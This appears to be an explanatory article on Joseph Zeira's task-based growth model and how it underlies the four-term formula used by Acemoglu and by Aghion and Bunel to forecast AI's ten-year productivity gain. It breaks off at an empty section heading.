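# Joseph Zeira's task model and the dispute over how much AI will raise productivity in ten years

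## Zeira's task model and the formula drawn from it

Task-based models in economics treat production as many separate tasks, each of which either workers or machines can perform. In these models, much of technical progress consists of machines taking over tasks that people used to do. The economist Joseph Zeira built a theory of growth on this idea in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), and forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect productivity now use much the same approach.

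Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.66% in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a gain of about 0.68 percentage points a year over the same period, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the cost it saves on each.

The dispute is about total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. The result is also called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. For example, suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, and capital earns a third of income and labor the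 rest. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labor for about 0.7, so TFP growth is the other 1.3 points.

### When a machine is worth buying

Zeira's 1998 article concerns innovations that reduce the need for labor and raise the need for capital. Its two main results are that only countries with high productivity adopt such innovations and that their adoption widens the productivity gap between countries. The mechanism is easiest to follow in a later version of the model, which Zeira presented in *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006) to explain world growth since the industrial revolution.

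A single final good requires a continuum of intermediate goods, numbered from 0 to 1. Workers can make a unit of good *i* with *l(i)* units of labor and *k(i)* units of capital, which here means tools and buildings. A machine that embodies *m(i)* units of capital can make the same unit with no workers at all. If *w* is the wage and *R* the cost of using a unit of capital, producers switch to the machine when

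R·m(i) ≤ R·k(i) + w·l(i)

that is, when the machine costs no more than the workers and their tools. The cleverness of the machine does not enter the condition except through its price. A machine that could do the job but costs more than the people doing it stays unused, or nobody troubles to invent it.

In a made-up example with two countries, four equally important groups of tasks make up all output. Each unit of a task takes one worker and no tools, and capital moves freely, so a machine costs the same everywhere. Competition makes the geometric mean of the task costs equal each country's general productivity, which in Zeira's account reflects such things as geography and infrastructure. Before any machines exist, the wage equals that productivity, say $40,000 a year in the first country and $10,000 in the second.

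Suppose a machine for the first group of tasks goes on sale at 20. Producers in the productive country buy it because it replaces workers who cost 40, but producers in the other country don't, because their workers cost only 10. The geometric average of task costs in the productive country must remain 40, so with a quarter of the tasks now costing 20, the wage in the rest rises to 50.4 (20 × 50.4³ ≈ 40⁴). A second machine, priced at 45, would have lost money at the old wage but is profitable at the new one, and its adoption raises the wage again, to 53.3. A third machine, priced at 80, is still too expensive to adopt. The wage in the poorer country is still 10, so the ratio between the two countries' wages has risen from 4 to 5.3, although the same machines were on sale in both.

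Growth in the model comes from a feedback between machines and wages. Machines increase the output of the goods they make, which makes an extra unit of every other good more valuable and so raises the wages of the people who make those other goods. Higher wages then justify costlier machines. In Zeira's 2006 version, this process continues forever if *A*/*b* exceeds 1 + ρ, where *A* is general productivity, *b* is the average capital cost of a machine across all tasks, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Growth then settles at a rate of *A*/(*b*(1 + ρ)) − 1 per period. Otherwise, industrialization stops partway or never begins.

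Zeira applied this to two regions, one on each side of the threshold. He noted that income per head in Western Europe, its offshoots and Japan had already risen by 60% between 1500 and 1820, compared with 7% elsewhere. In the model, monopoly discourages investment because higher profits come at the expense of wages, and cheap labor removes the reason to buy machines. In many other growth theories, higher profits encourage investment.

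### The model in one equation

For work on AI, economists usually strip the model down. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, do so in a few lines; the first of the three is the Aghion who later made the high forecast with Bunel. Output in their version is a product of tasks, each raised to a power that measures its importance (a Cobb-Douglas function). One unit of labor does one unit of any task that machines have not reached. After automation, one unit of capital does it instead. With labor and capital assigned in the best way, this reduces to

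Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

up to a constant, where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labor and *a* the share of tasks that machines perform. Under competition *a* is also the share of income that goes to capital.

The constant depends on *a*, which does no harm as long as *a* stays put. To see what automation itself contributes, the constant has to go back in. Suppose that all tasks are equally important. Capital spreads over a share *a* of them, so each automated task gets K/a units, and each remaining task gets L/(1−a) units of labor. Then

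ln Y = ln A + a·ln(K/a) + (1−a)·ln(L/(1−a))

Now raise *a* slightly and hold *K* and *L* fixed. Differentiating produces a −1 and a +1 that cancel, which leaves

d ln Y / da = ln(K/a) − ln(L/(1−a))

Competitive markets pay each factor what an extra unit of it adds to output, so R = aY/K and w = (1−a)Y/L. It follows that K/a equals Y/R and that L/(1−a) equals Y/w, and the difference between their logarithms is

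d ln Y / da = ln(w/R)

One unit of labor or capital does one unit of a task, so *w* is the cost of doing the task with labor and *R* the cost with capital. The gain from automation is the share of tasks that switch, multiplied by the proportional cost saving on each. If 1% of tasks switch and capital does them for 25% less, output rises by 0.01 × ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29%. All of this counts as TFP because no capital or labor has been added. Aghion and colleagues say in a note that automation raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor. In this version, that means *w* must exceed *R*.

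A task that switches exactly at break-even adds nothing to productivity, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. This is why the original 1998 model implies a Solow residual of zero. *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), a working paper by the economist Hideki Nakamura and Zeira, lists this as one of two shortcomings of the model, both of which contradict the historical record. The other is that labor's share of output falls to zero in the long run.

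The residual is zero in the 2006 version because inventors develop each machine, at no cost, as soon as there is demand for it. Wages rise gradually until they reach the cost of the next machine, and the task then passes from labor to the machine, so switching saves nothing. Zeira proves that output is a fixed function of capital and labor, so standard growth accounting credits all growth in output per worker to capital. He puts this less starkly in the paper, writing that TFP and capital accumulation are hard to separate because technology is built into the machines, and suggesting that measured TFP may largely reflect rising wages.

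In this model, AI raises TFP only if it is cheaper than the worker when it is introduced, like the first machine in the example, which cost half the wage. A technology that is only just cheap enough to use can be widely adopted and still barely raise TFP.

Because of the exponent, labor earns 1 − a of income, and this share heads to zero if machines keep taking over a fixed list of tasks. Growth should also speed up as they do. In the Aghion, Jones and Jones version, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−a), where *g* is the growth rate of *A*, because extra output turns into extra capital. If *g* is 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 2% when they do half. Yet both the growth rate and capital's share were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

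Economists have proposed several fixes. In 2006 Zeira added a second good, services such as education and the arts, which are produced without machines. If services make up two thirds of consumption and a period lasts 30 years, labor's share converges to 0.6. Aghion and colleagues get a stable share by making tasks harder to substitute for one another. Nakamura and Zeira let the number of tasks grow. In their model, new labor tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones, and the residual turns positive. Long-run growth in the model depends on the arrival of new tasks, while automation determines only how income is divided between labor and capital.

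Nakamura and Zeira also conclude that the unemployment caused by automation goes to zero. Each new machine costs more than the last, so automation can continue only if wages keep rising. For labor's share to stay above zero as wages rise, the number of tasks done by labor must keep growing. The tasks automated in any one period therefore become a shrinking fraction of the total, and the unemployment from automation shrinks too. This result depends heavily on the assumption that labor's share stays above zero, and Nakamura and Zeira concede that nobody can be sure of that.

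### From the model to the four-term formula

The step from single tasks to the whole economy requires only Hulten's theorem, not Zeira's model. The economist Charles Hulten proved the theorem for competitive economies in general. Under the theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises TFP by that part's share of GDP times the size of the improvement. If an industry makes up 2% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The result d ln Y / da = ln(w/R) is a special case, in which the improving part of the economy is the set of tasks that switch.

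Acemoglu applies a version of the theorem to AI. As long as AI works through cost savings or productivity improvements in particular tasks, the aggregate gain depends on what fraction of tasks it affects and how much it saves on average. Written out in full, the calculation has four terms:

ten-year TFP gain ≈ exposed share × profitable share × labor cost saving × labor share

The exposed share is the share of tasks, weighted by value, that AI could technically do or speed up. The profitable share is the fraction of those in which using AI costs less than it saves. The labor cost saving is the fraction of a task's labor cost that AI removes, and the labor share converts it into a saving on total cost, since wages are only part of what a task costs. With invented round numbers, an exposed share of 30%, a profitable share of one half, a saving of 20% and a labor share of 60% give 0.3 × 0.5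 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.018, a gain of 1.8% over ten years, or a little under 0.2 percentage points a year. Because the terms are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and two forecasters who differ moderately on each can reach very different estimates.

Each term has a counterpart in Zeira's work. Exposure is the set of tasks for which a machine exists. In the 2006 version, inventors can build a machine for any task, so that set is the whole economy and only cost limits automation. Profitability is the condition for adopting a machine. The saving is the difference between what the workers cost and what the machine costs. The labor share has a counterpart because workers in the 2006 model use tools and buildings, *k(i)*, and a saving on wages doesn't reduce that part of the cost.

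The formula differs from Zeira's model in a way that matters for the dispute. In the model, a single comparison of costs determines both whether a task switches and how much it saves. The formula treats the profitable share of tasks and the average saving as separate numbers, which a forecaster can take from two unrelated studies. A forecaster who raises the share without changing the average saving assumes that the extra tasks save as much as the earlier ones did, whereas in Zeira's model the last tasks to switch save almost nothing.

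The formula leaves out much of Zeira's theory. Hulten's theorem holds whatever the production function inside each task, so the formula treats AI that makes workers faster in the same way as AI that replaces them. More important, it takes wages and prices as given and so omits the feedback between machines and wages. Applied to the productive country in the example, at its starting wage of 40, it would count only the first machine, which halves the cost of a quarter of tasks and so raises TFP by ¼ × ln 2, or about 17%. It would miss the second machine, which adds nearly 3% more and is profitable only because the first one raised wages. It would also miss the capital that flows in to build both machines. That capital is not TFP, but it is part of the reason wages in the example end up a third higher.

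Leaving out the feedback may make the formula's estimate too low, but this is less certain than the example suggests. Wages rise in the example because the country can draw on outside capital. In the one-equation version with *K* fixed, automation raises output but also shifts some income from workers to the owners of capital, and the wage rises only if ln(w/R) is larger than 1/(1−a). When machines already do a third of the tasks, labor must cost about four and a half times as much as capital in the tasks that switch for the wage to rise. *The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) likewise finds that with capital fixed, automation lowers employment and labor's share and may lower wages.

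In their full model, capital accumulates and researchers choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. This model contains a feedback opposite to Zeira's, because automation lowers the cost of producing with labor, which discourages further automation. The two kinds of innovation can then keep pace with each other, unless capital is so cheap relative to wages in the long run that machines eventually do every task. Either feedback may be weak over ten years, and the four-term formula in effect assumes that both are.

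### The line of descent

Nakamura and Zeira credit David Champernowne with the first model of this kind. In 1961 he used tasks that either labor or machines could perform to explain where an economy-wide production function comes from. Zeira later put such a model inside a theory of growth, with wages and adoption determined together. The published version of Nakamura and Zeira's paper, *Automation and unemployment* (2024), credits both men with introducing task-based models.

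Zeira wrote of intermediate goods, not tasks. Aghion and colleagues say they took the word "tasks" from a 2011 paper by Acemoglu and David Autor, and they name Zeira's 1998 article and an early version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's work as the two key papers they build on. *The Race Between Machine and Man*, the working paper behind Acemoglu and Restrepo's article, lists Zeira's 1998 article in its references, but the May 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper on AI does not list Zeira at all. The omission is understandable, since the paper's headline number is calculated from Hulten's theorem and a set of measured shares. Zeira's adoption condition still appears in the paper as the second of the four terms.

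Zeira's writing with Nakamura has focused on jobs. In a 2018 column, also titled *Automation and unemployment*, they mention AI as one more technology that can replace workers. The column appeared six years before Acemoglu's estimate and does not address how much AI might add to productivity.

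## Acemoglu's case for a small gain

Acemoglu wrote his paper as a check on some very large forecasts. The bank Goldman Sachs had predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world GDP by 7% and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. The consulting firm McKinsey thought AI and other automation could add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu accepts that AI makes people faster at many tasks, and he bases his estimate of cost savings on experiments in which it did. But he argues that the total gain can be large only if at least one term in the four-term formula is large, and that existing studies don't support such a value.

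### The four inputs

Acemoglu bases his estimate of the exposed share on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged which work tasks a language model, or software built on one, could affect. *GPTs are GPTs* found that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half, but it did not predict when. Acemoglu uses a finer index from the same project, which estimates how much of each task AI could take over, in steps of a quarter. He counts only tasks scoring above one half as exposed, which leaves 4,089 of some 19,000. He then groups tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its total pay. Exposed work comes to 20% of the wage bill, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

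The profitable share comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied computer vision, meaning systems that interpret images. They identified 414 vision tasks in US businesses and surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated what a system that accurate would cost and compared this with the pay of the workers it would replace. In their base case, the engineering alone costs $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year afterwards. If a small bakery's five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, that task costs the owner about $14,000 a year, far too little to justify a custom camera system. Across the economy, firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of vision work, measured by pay. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks, which gives 0.20 × 0.23, or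 4.6%, of GDP affected by AI within ten years.

Acemoglu puts the labor cost saving at 27%, the average of the results of two studies, 40% and 14%. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks, such as press releases and short reports, that were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. The half given access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed a company that introduced an AI assistant for its customer service staff in stages. The study covered 5,179 agents, including a comparison group without the tool, according to the review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Agents with access worked about 14% faster on average, though the best fifth gained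 nothing.

The last input is a labor share of 0.535, an average across industries that gives more weight to those with more exposed work. The estimate is then

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144 (saving on total cost in an affected task)

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066 (ten-year TFP gain)

TFP is 0.66% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points in annual growth.

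### Variants

Acemoglu leaves a third experiment out of the baseline. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to build a simple web server in JavaScript, with or without the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The 95 programmers had a narrow, well-defined assignment, and *Dear Diary* (2024) reports that those with Copilot cut their programming time by 55.8%. Acemoglu doubts that this result carries over to other jobs, because Copilot had been trained extensively on exactly this kind of material. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, supports his doubt, reporting that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller effect.

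| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Baseline | TFP 0.66% |
| Savings from Peng and colleagues included | TFP 0.89% |
| AI costs fall 10% a year, profitable share 30% | TFP about 0.9% |
| Smaller savings in hard tasks | TFP 0.53% |
| Capital grows in step with output | GDP 0.93–1.16% |
| Large investment boom | GDP 1.40–1.56% |

The GDP figures are higher because AI also leads firms to invest. Capital earns 43% of income in US private business, so if capital grows as fast as output, GDP rises by 1/(1 − 0.43) times the TFP gain, or about 1.75 times. The higher range assumes that investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation, and that all of this investment happens within the decade. The lower number in each range allows for hard tasks. Acemoglu considers TFP the better guide to welfare because the extra investment has to come out of consumption.

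Goldman's figure of 1.5 points of growth a year compounds to about 16% over ten years, which on Acemoglu's conversion would take a TFP gain of about 9%. With savings of 14.4% per task, AI would have to affect tasks worth more than 60% of GDP, three times the share he counts as exposed. Even if every exposed task were profitable to do with AI, the TFP gain would be 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9%. Reaching Goldman's figure would require far more exposure, far larger savings, or an effect that the formula doesn't include.

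Acemoglu regards 0.66% as an upper bound, partly because the formula ignores the pace of adoption. A survey found that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Many exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to adopt AI slowly. Firms also have to reorganize before a new technology raises their productivity. He cites a 1997 prediction by Jeremy Greenwood and Mehmet Yorukoglu that, for digital technologies, the early period of little productivity gain lasts at least 20 years. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

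### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu does quantify a third reason for caution, which is that the experiments tested AI on work that suits it. What he calls easy-to-learn tasks, such as keeping equipment records, have an outcome anyone can observe and a fairly simple rule linking the problem to the right action. Hard-to-learn tasks, such as interviewing credit card applicants, depend on context and have no agreed measure of success. AI has to learn these from what workers usually do, so Acemoglu expects it to improve less on their performance.

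To sort the exposed tasks into easy and hard, his research assistant first classified the main verb in each task description. "Compute", "draft" and "transcribe" counted as easy, "diagnose", "advise" and "hire" as hard, and verbs such as "analyse" as neither. He did the same by hand for 332 broader categories of work activity. A text-analysis program then grouped all the task descriptions into 100 clusters by the words they share. Finally, a machine-learning model trained on 500 hand-labeled tasks combined the three kinds of information to estimate the probability that each exposed task was easy.

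By this method 72.6% of exposed work is easy, when weighted by pay. The affected 4.6% of GDP therefore splits into 3.3% easy and 1.3% hard. Acemoglu keeps the 27% labor saving for easy tasks but assumes only 7% for hard ones, which becomes 3.7% of total cost. The calculation is now

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

or 0.53%, the estimate he considers more reasonable. The 7% is a guess. He reasons that savings fell from 56% in programming to 40% in writing and 14% in customer service as the work got more complicated, and he takes half of the last figure for tasks that are harder still. The sorting is rough too: the model thinks that writing academic papers on climate studies is probably easy, which Acemoglu himself doubts. But little depends on either. If AI saved nothing at all in hard tasks, the total would be about 0.48%, and if it saved as much as in easy ones, the total would be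 back at 0.66%.

### How well the inputs fit the formula

The 27% combines two different measures. Noy and Zhang measured the time a task took, whereas the customer service study measured mainly how many problems agents resolved per hour, as *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, notes. An agent who resolves 14% more problems per hour spends 12.3% less time on each (1 − 1/1.14). Using that figure lowers the average from 27% to 26% and the final estimate to 0.64%.

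Converting time savings into output per hour instead makes more difference. A writer who needs 40% less time can produce 67% more per hour, which makes the average rise in output per hour 40% and would bring the total gain to about 1%. Time saved is the right measure, because the formula uses cost savings. But Hulten's theorem is exact only for small improvements, and a 40% cut is not small. If tasks combine as in the one-equation version of Zeira's model, and labor and capital combine in the same way inside each task, the logarithm of the cost ratio replaces the percentage saved. The average then becomes 0.32 and the gain 0.79%.

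Acemoglu also ignores changes in quality, which rose in the writing experiment and fell slightly in customer service, though the fall was not statistically significant. He does not deduct the price of the AI tool from the time it saves. Still, his figure is not low compared with later research. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, a meta-analysis by Coupé and Wu (2025), found an average productivity gain of 17% across studies.

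Acemoglu's estimate probably changed between versions because the labor share changed. In April 2024 he put the ten-year gain at 0.71%. With the other inputs at their current values, that implies a labor share of about 0.57 (0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071). This matches a capital share of 43% in private business, and it is close to the 0.576 he reports for labor before adjusting for exposure. The later figure of 0.535 is lower because exposed work is concentrated in industries where wages make up a little less of the total. The revision therefore doesn't seem to reflect a change in his view of AI. The version that the journal *Economic Policy* published in 2025 keeps his estimates of 0.66% and 0.53%.

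The profitable share is a much weaker input. Acemoglu describes the 23% as the share of vision work that firms can profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using costs at the time. They treat later years separately, in scenarios where system costs fall 10% to 50% a year. In his variant, Acemoglu uses the slowest of these declines and calls it "quite aggressive", arguing that cheaper chips do little to reduce the cost of data and programmers.

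The 23% figure also applies only if each firm builds its own system. If one system could do a given task for the whole economy, automation would be cost-effective for 88% of vision work. Putting 88% into Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 2.5%, almost four times his baseline, with no change in what AI can do. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that vendors could get close to 88% soon, because firms are slow to outsource tasks and reluctant to share the data that a common system would need.

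Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of US pay, and Acemoglu extends the 23% result to work worth 20% of it. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source for the rest of AI. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which presents the same result, gives the step some support. It argues that computer vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects, and that fitting a system to each business is what makes AI expensive. But Svanberg and colleagues themselves think that language systems transfer between settings much better than vision systems do, and that firms often have plenty of text to train them on. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment used ChatGPT without any customization. The 23% figure looks too low for that kind of writing, but it is more plausible for work that depends on a company's own products and records,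 where some customization is still necessary.

### Omitted channels

Acemoglu's formula covers tasks that AI takes over and tasks in which it makes workers more productive. He discusses three other ways AI could raise productivity but leaves them out of his estimate: better performance in tasks that machines already do, entirely new tasks, and faster science. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* that these omitted channels are the largest. Acemoglu presents 0.66% as an upper bound on AI's total effect. If Tabarrok is right, it is not an upper bound, and it could be a poor forecast of the total effect even if it is accurate for what it measures.

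Acemoglu leaves out gains on tasks already automated because, he argues, generative AI affects different work from the robots, factory equipment and software of the previous wave. He cites Eloundou and colleagues, who found a negative association between exposure to AI and exposure to robots or routine manual work. That is good evidence about factories but weak evidence about software, and his own example of the omitted channel is an automated IT security task that generative AI could do better. AI can also keep improving at the tasks it has only just taken over, whereas the savings in the formula come from tools that researchers had already tested by 2023. This second kind of improvement could add only a limited amount, because even if AI removed the entire labor cost of the affected 4.6% of GDP, the gain would be 0.046 × 0.535, again about 2.5%.

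The gains from new tasks have no such limit. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks and products were an important part of the gains from electricity and the internet, and in his earlier work with Restrepo, new tasks keep automation from steadily displacing labor. He leaves them out here because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is not trying to create them. He argues that it concentrates on automation and on making money from personal data, and that changing direction may require new institutions and regulation.

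He adds that some new tasks would do harm while still counting toward GDP. He illustrates this with an experiment in which college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 to have everyone they knew, themselves included, leave the platforms. He treats this as a loss of 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, if manipulative uses of AI brought in revenue worth 2% of GDP, welfare would fall by the equivalent of 0.72%. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative, and it doesn't estimate how many of the new tasks would be harmful. It is a reason to discount a GDP gain from new tasks, but not to assume the productivity gain is zero.

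Acemoglu excludes faster science because he thinks large-scale advances are unlikely within ten years. He made this judgment about timing in 2024, and nothing in the model supports or contradicts it. Leaving science out is easier to defend when estimating measured productivity than when estimating discovery, since a new drug or material raises TFP only after firms have developed it and put it into production.

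Acemoglu thinks much larger gains are possible. For example, an electrician facing a fault in unfamiliar equipment could use an AI system that supplied reliable information on the spot, and nurses, teachers and factory workers have similar problems to solve. He doubts that general-purpose chatbots are the right design for this, and he does not expect the larger gains unless the industry changes what it builds.

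## Aghion and Bunel's case for a gain ten times larger

Aghion and Bunel's short note *AI and Growth* appeared in June 2024, two months after an early version of Acemoglu's paper. It makes two forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth over the following decade. The first, based on past technologies, is 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The second, which uses Acemoglu's formula with different numbers, is 0.68 points a year.

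The two sides share much of their theory. In an earlier survey, *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, Aghion, Bunel and the economist Céline Antonin call Zeira's 1998 model the simplest illustration of how AI can raise growth. In their account, automation replaces labor, whose supply is limited, with capital, which can keep accumulating.

### Electricity and information technology as guides

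Electric power did little for factory productivity at first. In the early twentieth century, factories still drove their machines from one central shaft, as water mills had, which forced them to place similar machines side by side. From the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run on its own, so managers could arrange the machines more efficiently, and the assembly line followed. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the gains came about thirty years after the invention.

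To measure those gains, they compare growth rates before and during each boom. In Europe, labor productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, a rise of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, as information technology spread, a rise of 0.8 points. If AI matches one of these two technologies, it would add 1.3 or 0.8 points to annual productivity growth. Either would be a large change for a country like France, where they put potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year.

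This method assumes that AI will affect productivity as much as electricity or computers did, without measuring anything about AI itself. It also attributes each earlier acceleration entirely to one technology. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but parts of Europe were still rebuilding after 1920, so electricity may not account for the full 1.3 points.

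The timing is also uncertain. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so a thirty-year lag puts the gains in the next few years. But Svanberg and colleagues say that deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, has been dominant since 2012. Counting from then, the same lag would put the gains in the early 2040s, after the forecast ends.

The historical figures are for labor productivity, which also rises when workers get more capital, so they aren't directly comparable with TFP. In Acemoglu's conversion, output grows about 1.75 times as much as TFP when capital keeps pace with output. By that rule, 0.8 to 1.3 points of labor productivity growth correspond to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points of TFP growth. The formula's estimate of 0.68 falls inside this range, so the two methods agree more closely than they appear to before the conversion.

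### New numbers in Acemoglu's formula

Aghion and Bunel use a range of 0.185 to 0.68 for the exposed share. The low figure is an estimate for advanced countries from a 2023 working paper by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond for the International Labour Organization. The high figure is for the United Kingdom and comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a 2023 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues.

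The profitable share runs from 0.23, the result for computer vision that Acemoglu used, to 0.80, which they take from a scenario in the same study where costs halve every year. The labor cost saving runs from Acemoglu's 0.27 to 0.40, an average over three experiments. They keep the labor share at 0.57 throughout. Multiplying the low values together, and then the high ones, gives

0.185 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0065

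0.68 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.124

These are gains of 0.65% and 12.4% over ten years, or about 0.07 and 1.24 points a year. The central case is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684

or 6.8% over ten years, which is 0.68 points a year. The equation printed in the note ends in "x10", although turning a ten-year gain into an annual one means dividing by ten. The digits still come out right, because converting a fraction to a percentage multiplies it by 100.

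Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but they calculated it from one value for each term rather than taking the median of a set of results. The values they chose tend to be high. The saving of 0.40 is the top of its range, and the exposed share of 0.60 is near the top of its range. Using the midpoint of every range instead gives 0.43 points a year.

The table compares the central case with Acemoglu's baseline by dividing one set of inputs by the other. Neither paper contains this breakdown. Because the ratios multiply, each term's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio.

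| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labor cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 3% |
| Ten-year TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

### The exposed share

The 60% is Pizzinelli and colleagues' figure for the share of US workers in highly exposed occupations, not a share of tasks or of GDP. They start with an existing index that links ten uses of AI, such as image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities related to what AI does. They call an occupation highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation. In a presentation, the IMF (2024) likewise reported that about 60% of workers in advanced economies are in high-exposure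 occupations.

By this definition, about half of all occupations are highly exposed whatever AI can do. If AI became twice as capable in every job, the ranking would stay the same and so would the 60%. The figure differs between countries only because their mix of occupations differs. It is 26% in India, where many people farm. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the index only compares occupations with one another, so it can't show how many workers are exposed in absolute terms.

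Aghion and Bunel acknowledge part of the problem. They describe the 60% as a share of tasks and assume that the share of GDP is similar, as long as exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors. But the formula treats all work in highly exposed occupations as work for AI. Law is one of these occupations, so the exposed work would include persuading a jury, which Pizzinelli and colleagues give as an example of communication that AI can't fully replicate.

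Weighting workers by pay would raise the 60% figure, because high earners mostly work in exposed occupations. Counting only the tasks that AI can do would lower it, probably by much more. If AI could do a third of the work in highly exposed occupations and none elsewhere, the exposed share would be 20%, the same as Acemoglu's.

A better argument for a number above 20% is that Acemoglu's cutoff excludes many partly affected tasks. Svanberg and colleagues cite the same project by Eloundou and colleagues as finding that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks. Counting the partly affected tasks would raise the exposed share, although AI would presumably save less in each. Acemoglu's 20% may therefore be too low, but the source of the 60% does not support using that figure here. Replacing 0.60 with 0.20 and keeping the rest of the central case unchanged cuts the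 estimate from 0.68 to 0.23 percentage points a year.

### The profitable share

Aghion and Bunel object that Acemoglu keeps his 23% fixed for ten years, as if AI systems would not get cheaper. This is a fair criticism of his baseline, though not of his variant with falling costs.

Their replacement figure of 50% has a weaker basis. Svanberg and colleagues simulated annual falls of 10%, 20% and 50% in the cost of a whole vision system, including engineering, data and computing. Half of vision work becomes worth automating by 2026 if costs fall by 50% a year, but the share is still below half in 2042 if they fall by 10%. Aghion and Bunel apply a 22% annual fall in the price of computing alone to these scenarios and get a share of about 50% after ten years.

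They attribute the 22% to *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a 2022 Epoch AI study by Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. The study covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That implies the price of computing power fell about 24% a year, so 22% is reasonable for chips. Chips have kept improving, and Epoch AI rates Nvidia's recent GB300 as about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 from 2016.

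But computing is a small part of what a vision system costs. In Svanberg and colleagues' model, computing costs at most 40 cents for each hour of work the system replaces, while engineering costs $1.765 million up front. They also based their 23% estimate on computing getting 22% cheaper each year of a system's five-year life. In their most favorable case for individual firms, data and computing are free and a small engineering team costs $165,000 up front and about $123,000 a year. Even then, only 49% of vision work is worth automating, so cheaper chips alone can't raise the share to 50%.

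The top of the range, 80%, is harder to defend. It requires the cost of the whole system to halve every year. Aghion and Bunel base this scenario on a finding that the computing power of AI models has doubled every nine to ten months since 2016. But that finding is about the size of training runs, which also grows when developers spend more. They caution that doubling computing power does not halve costs, which is why they use 22% in their central case.

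Aghion and Bunel also object that the 23% covers only vision, and that AI has improved faster at recognizing handwriting and speech. But AI can become more capable without costing less to use. The cost of a language system depends more on who builds it than on how fast AI improves. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later study by several of Svanberg's co-authors, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) assume that firms can automate part of a task rather than all of it. They estimate the profitable share at about 11% when each firm builds its own system, and find that it rises sharply when firms share one. They expect the same pattern for language models.

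Firms can rent language models from a few suppliers instead of building their own. That makes 50% plausible wherever a standard model needs little customization, and easier to defend than the calculation behind it.

Automating a task saves little when it first becomes profitable, as in Zeira's model, but Aghion and Bunel apply the full 40% saving to every task they add. If the saving were 20% on tasks beyond the original 23%, their central estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.50 percentage points a year. The saving on those tasks would grow gradually as prices fell further.

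### The labor cost saving and the labor share

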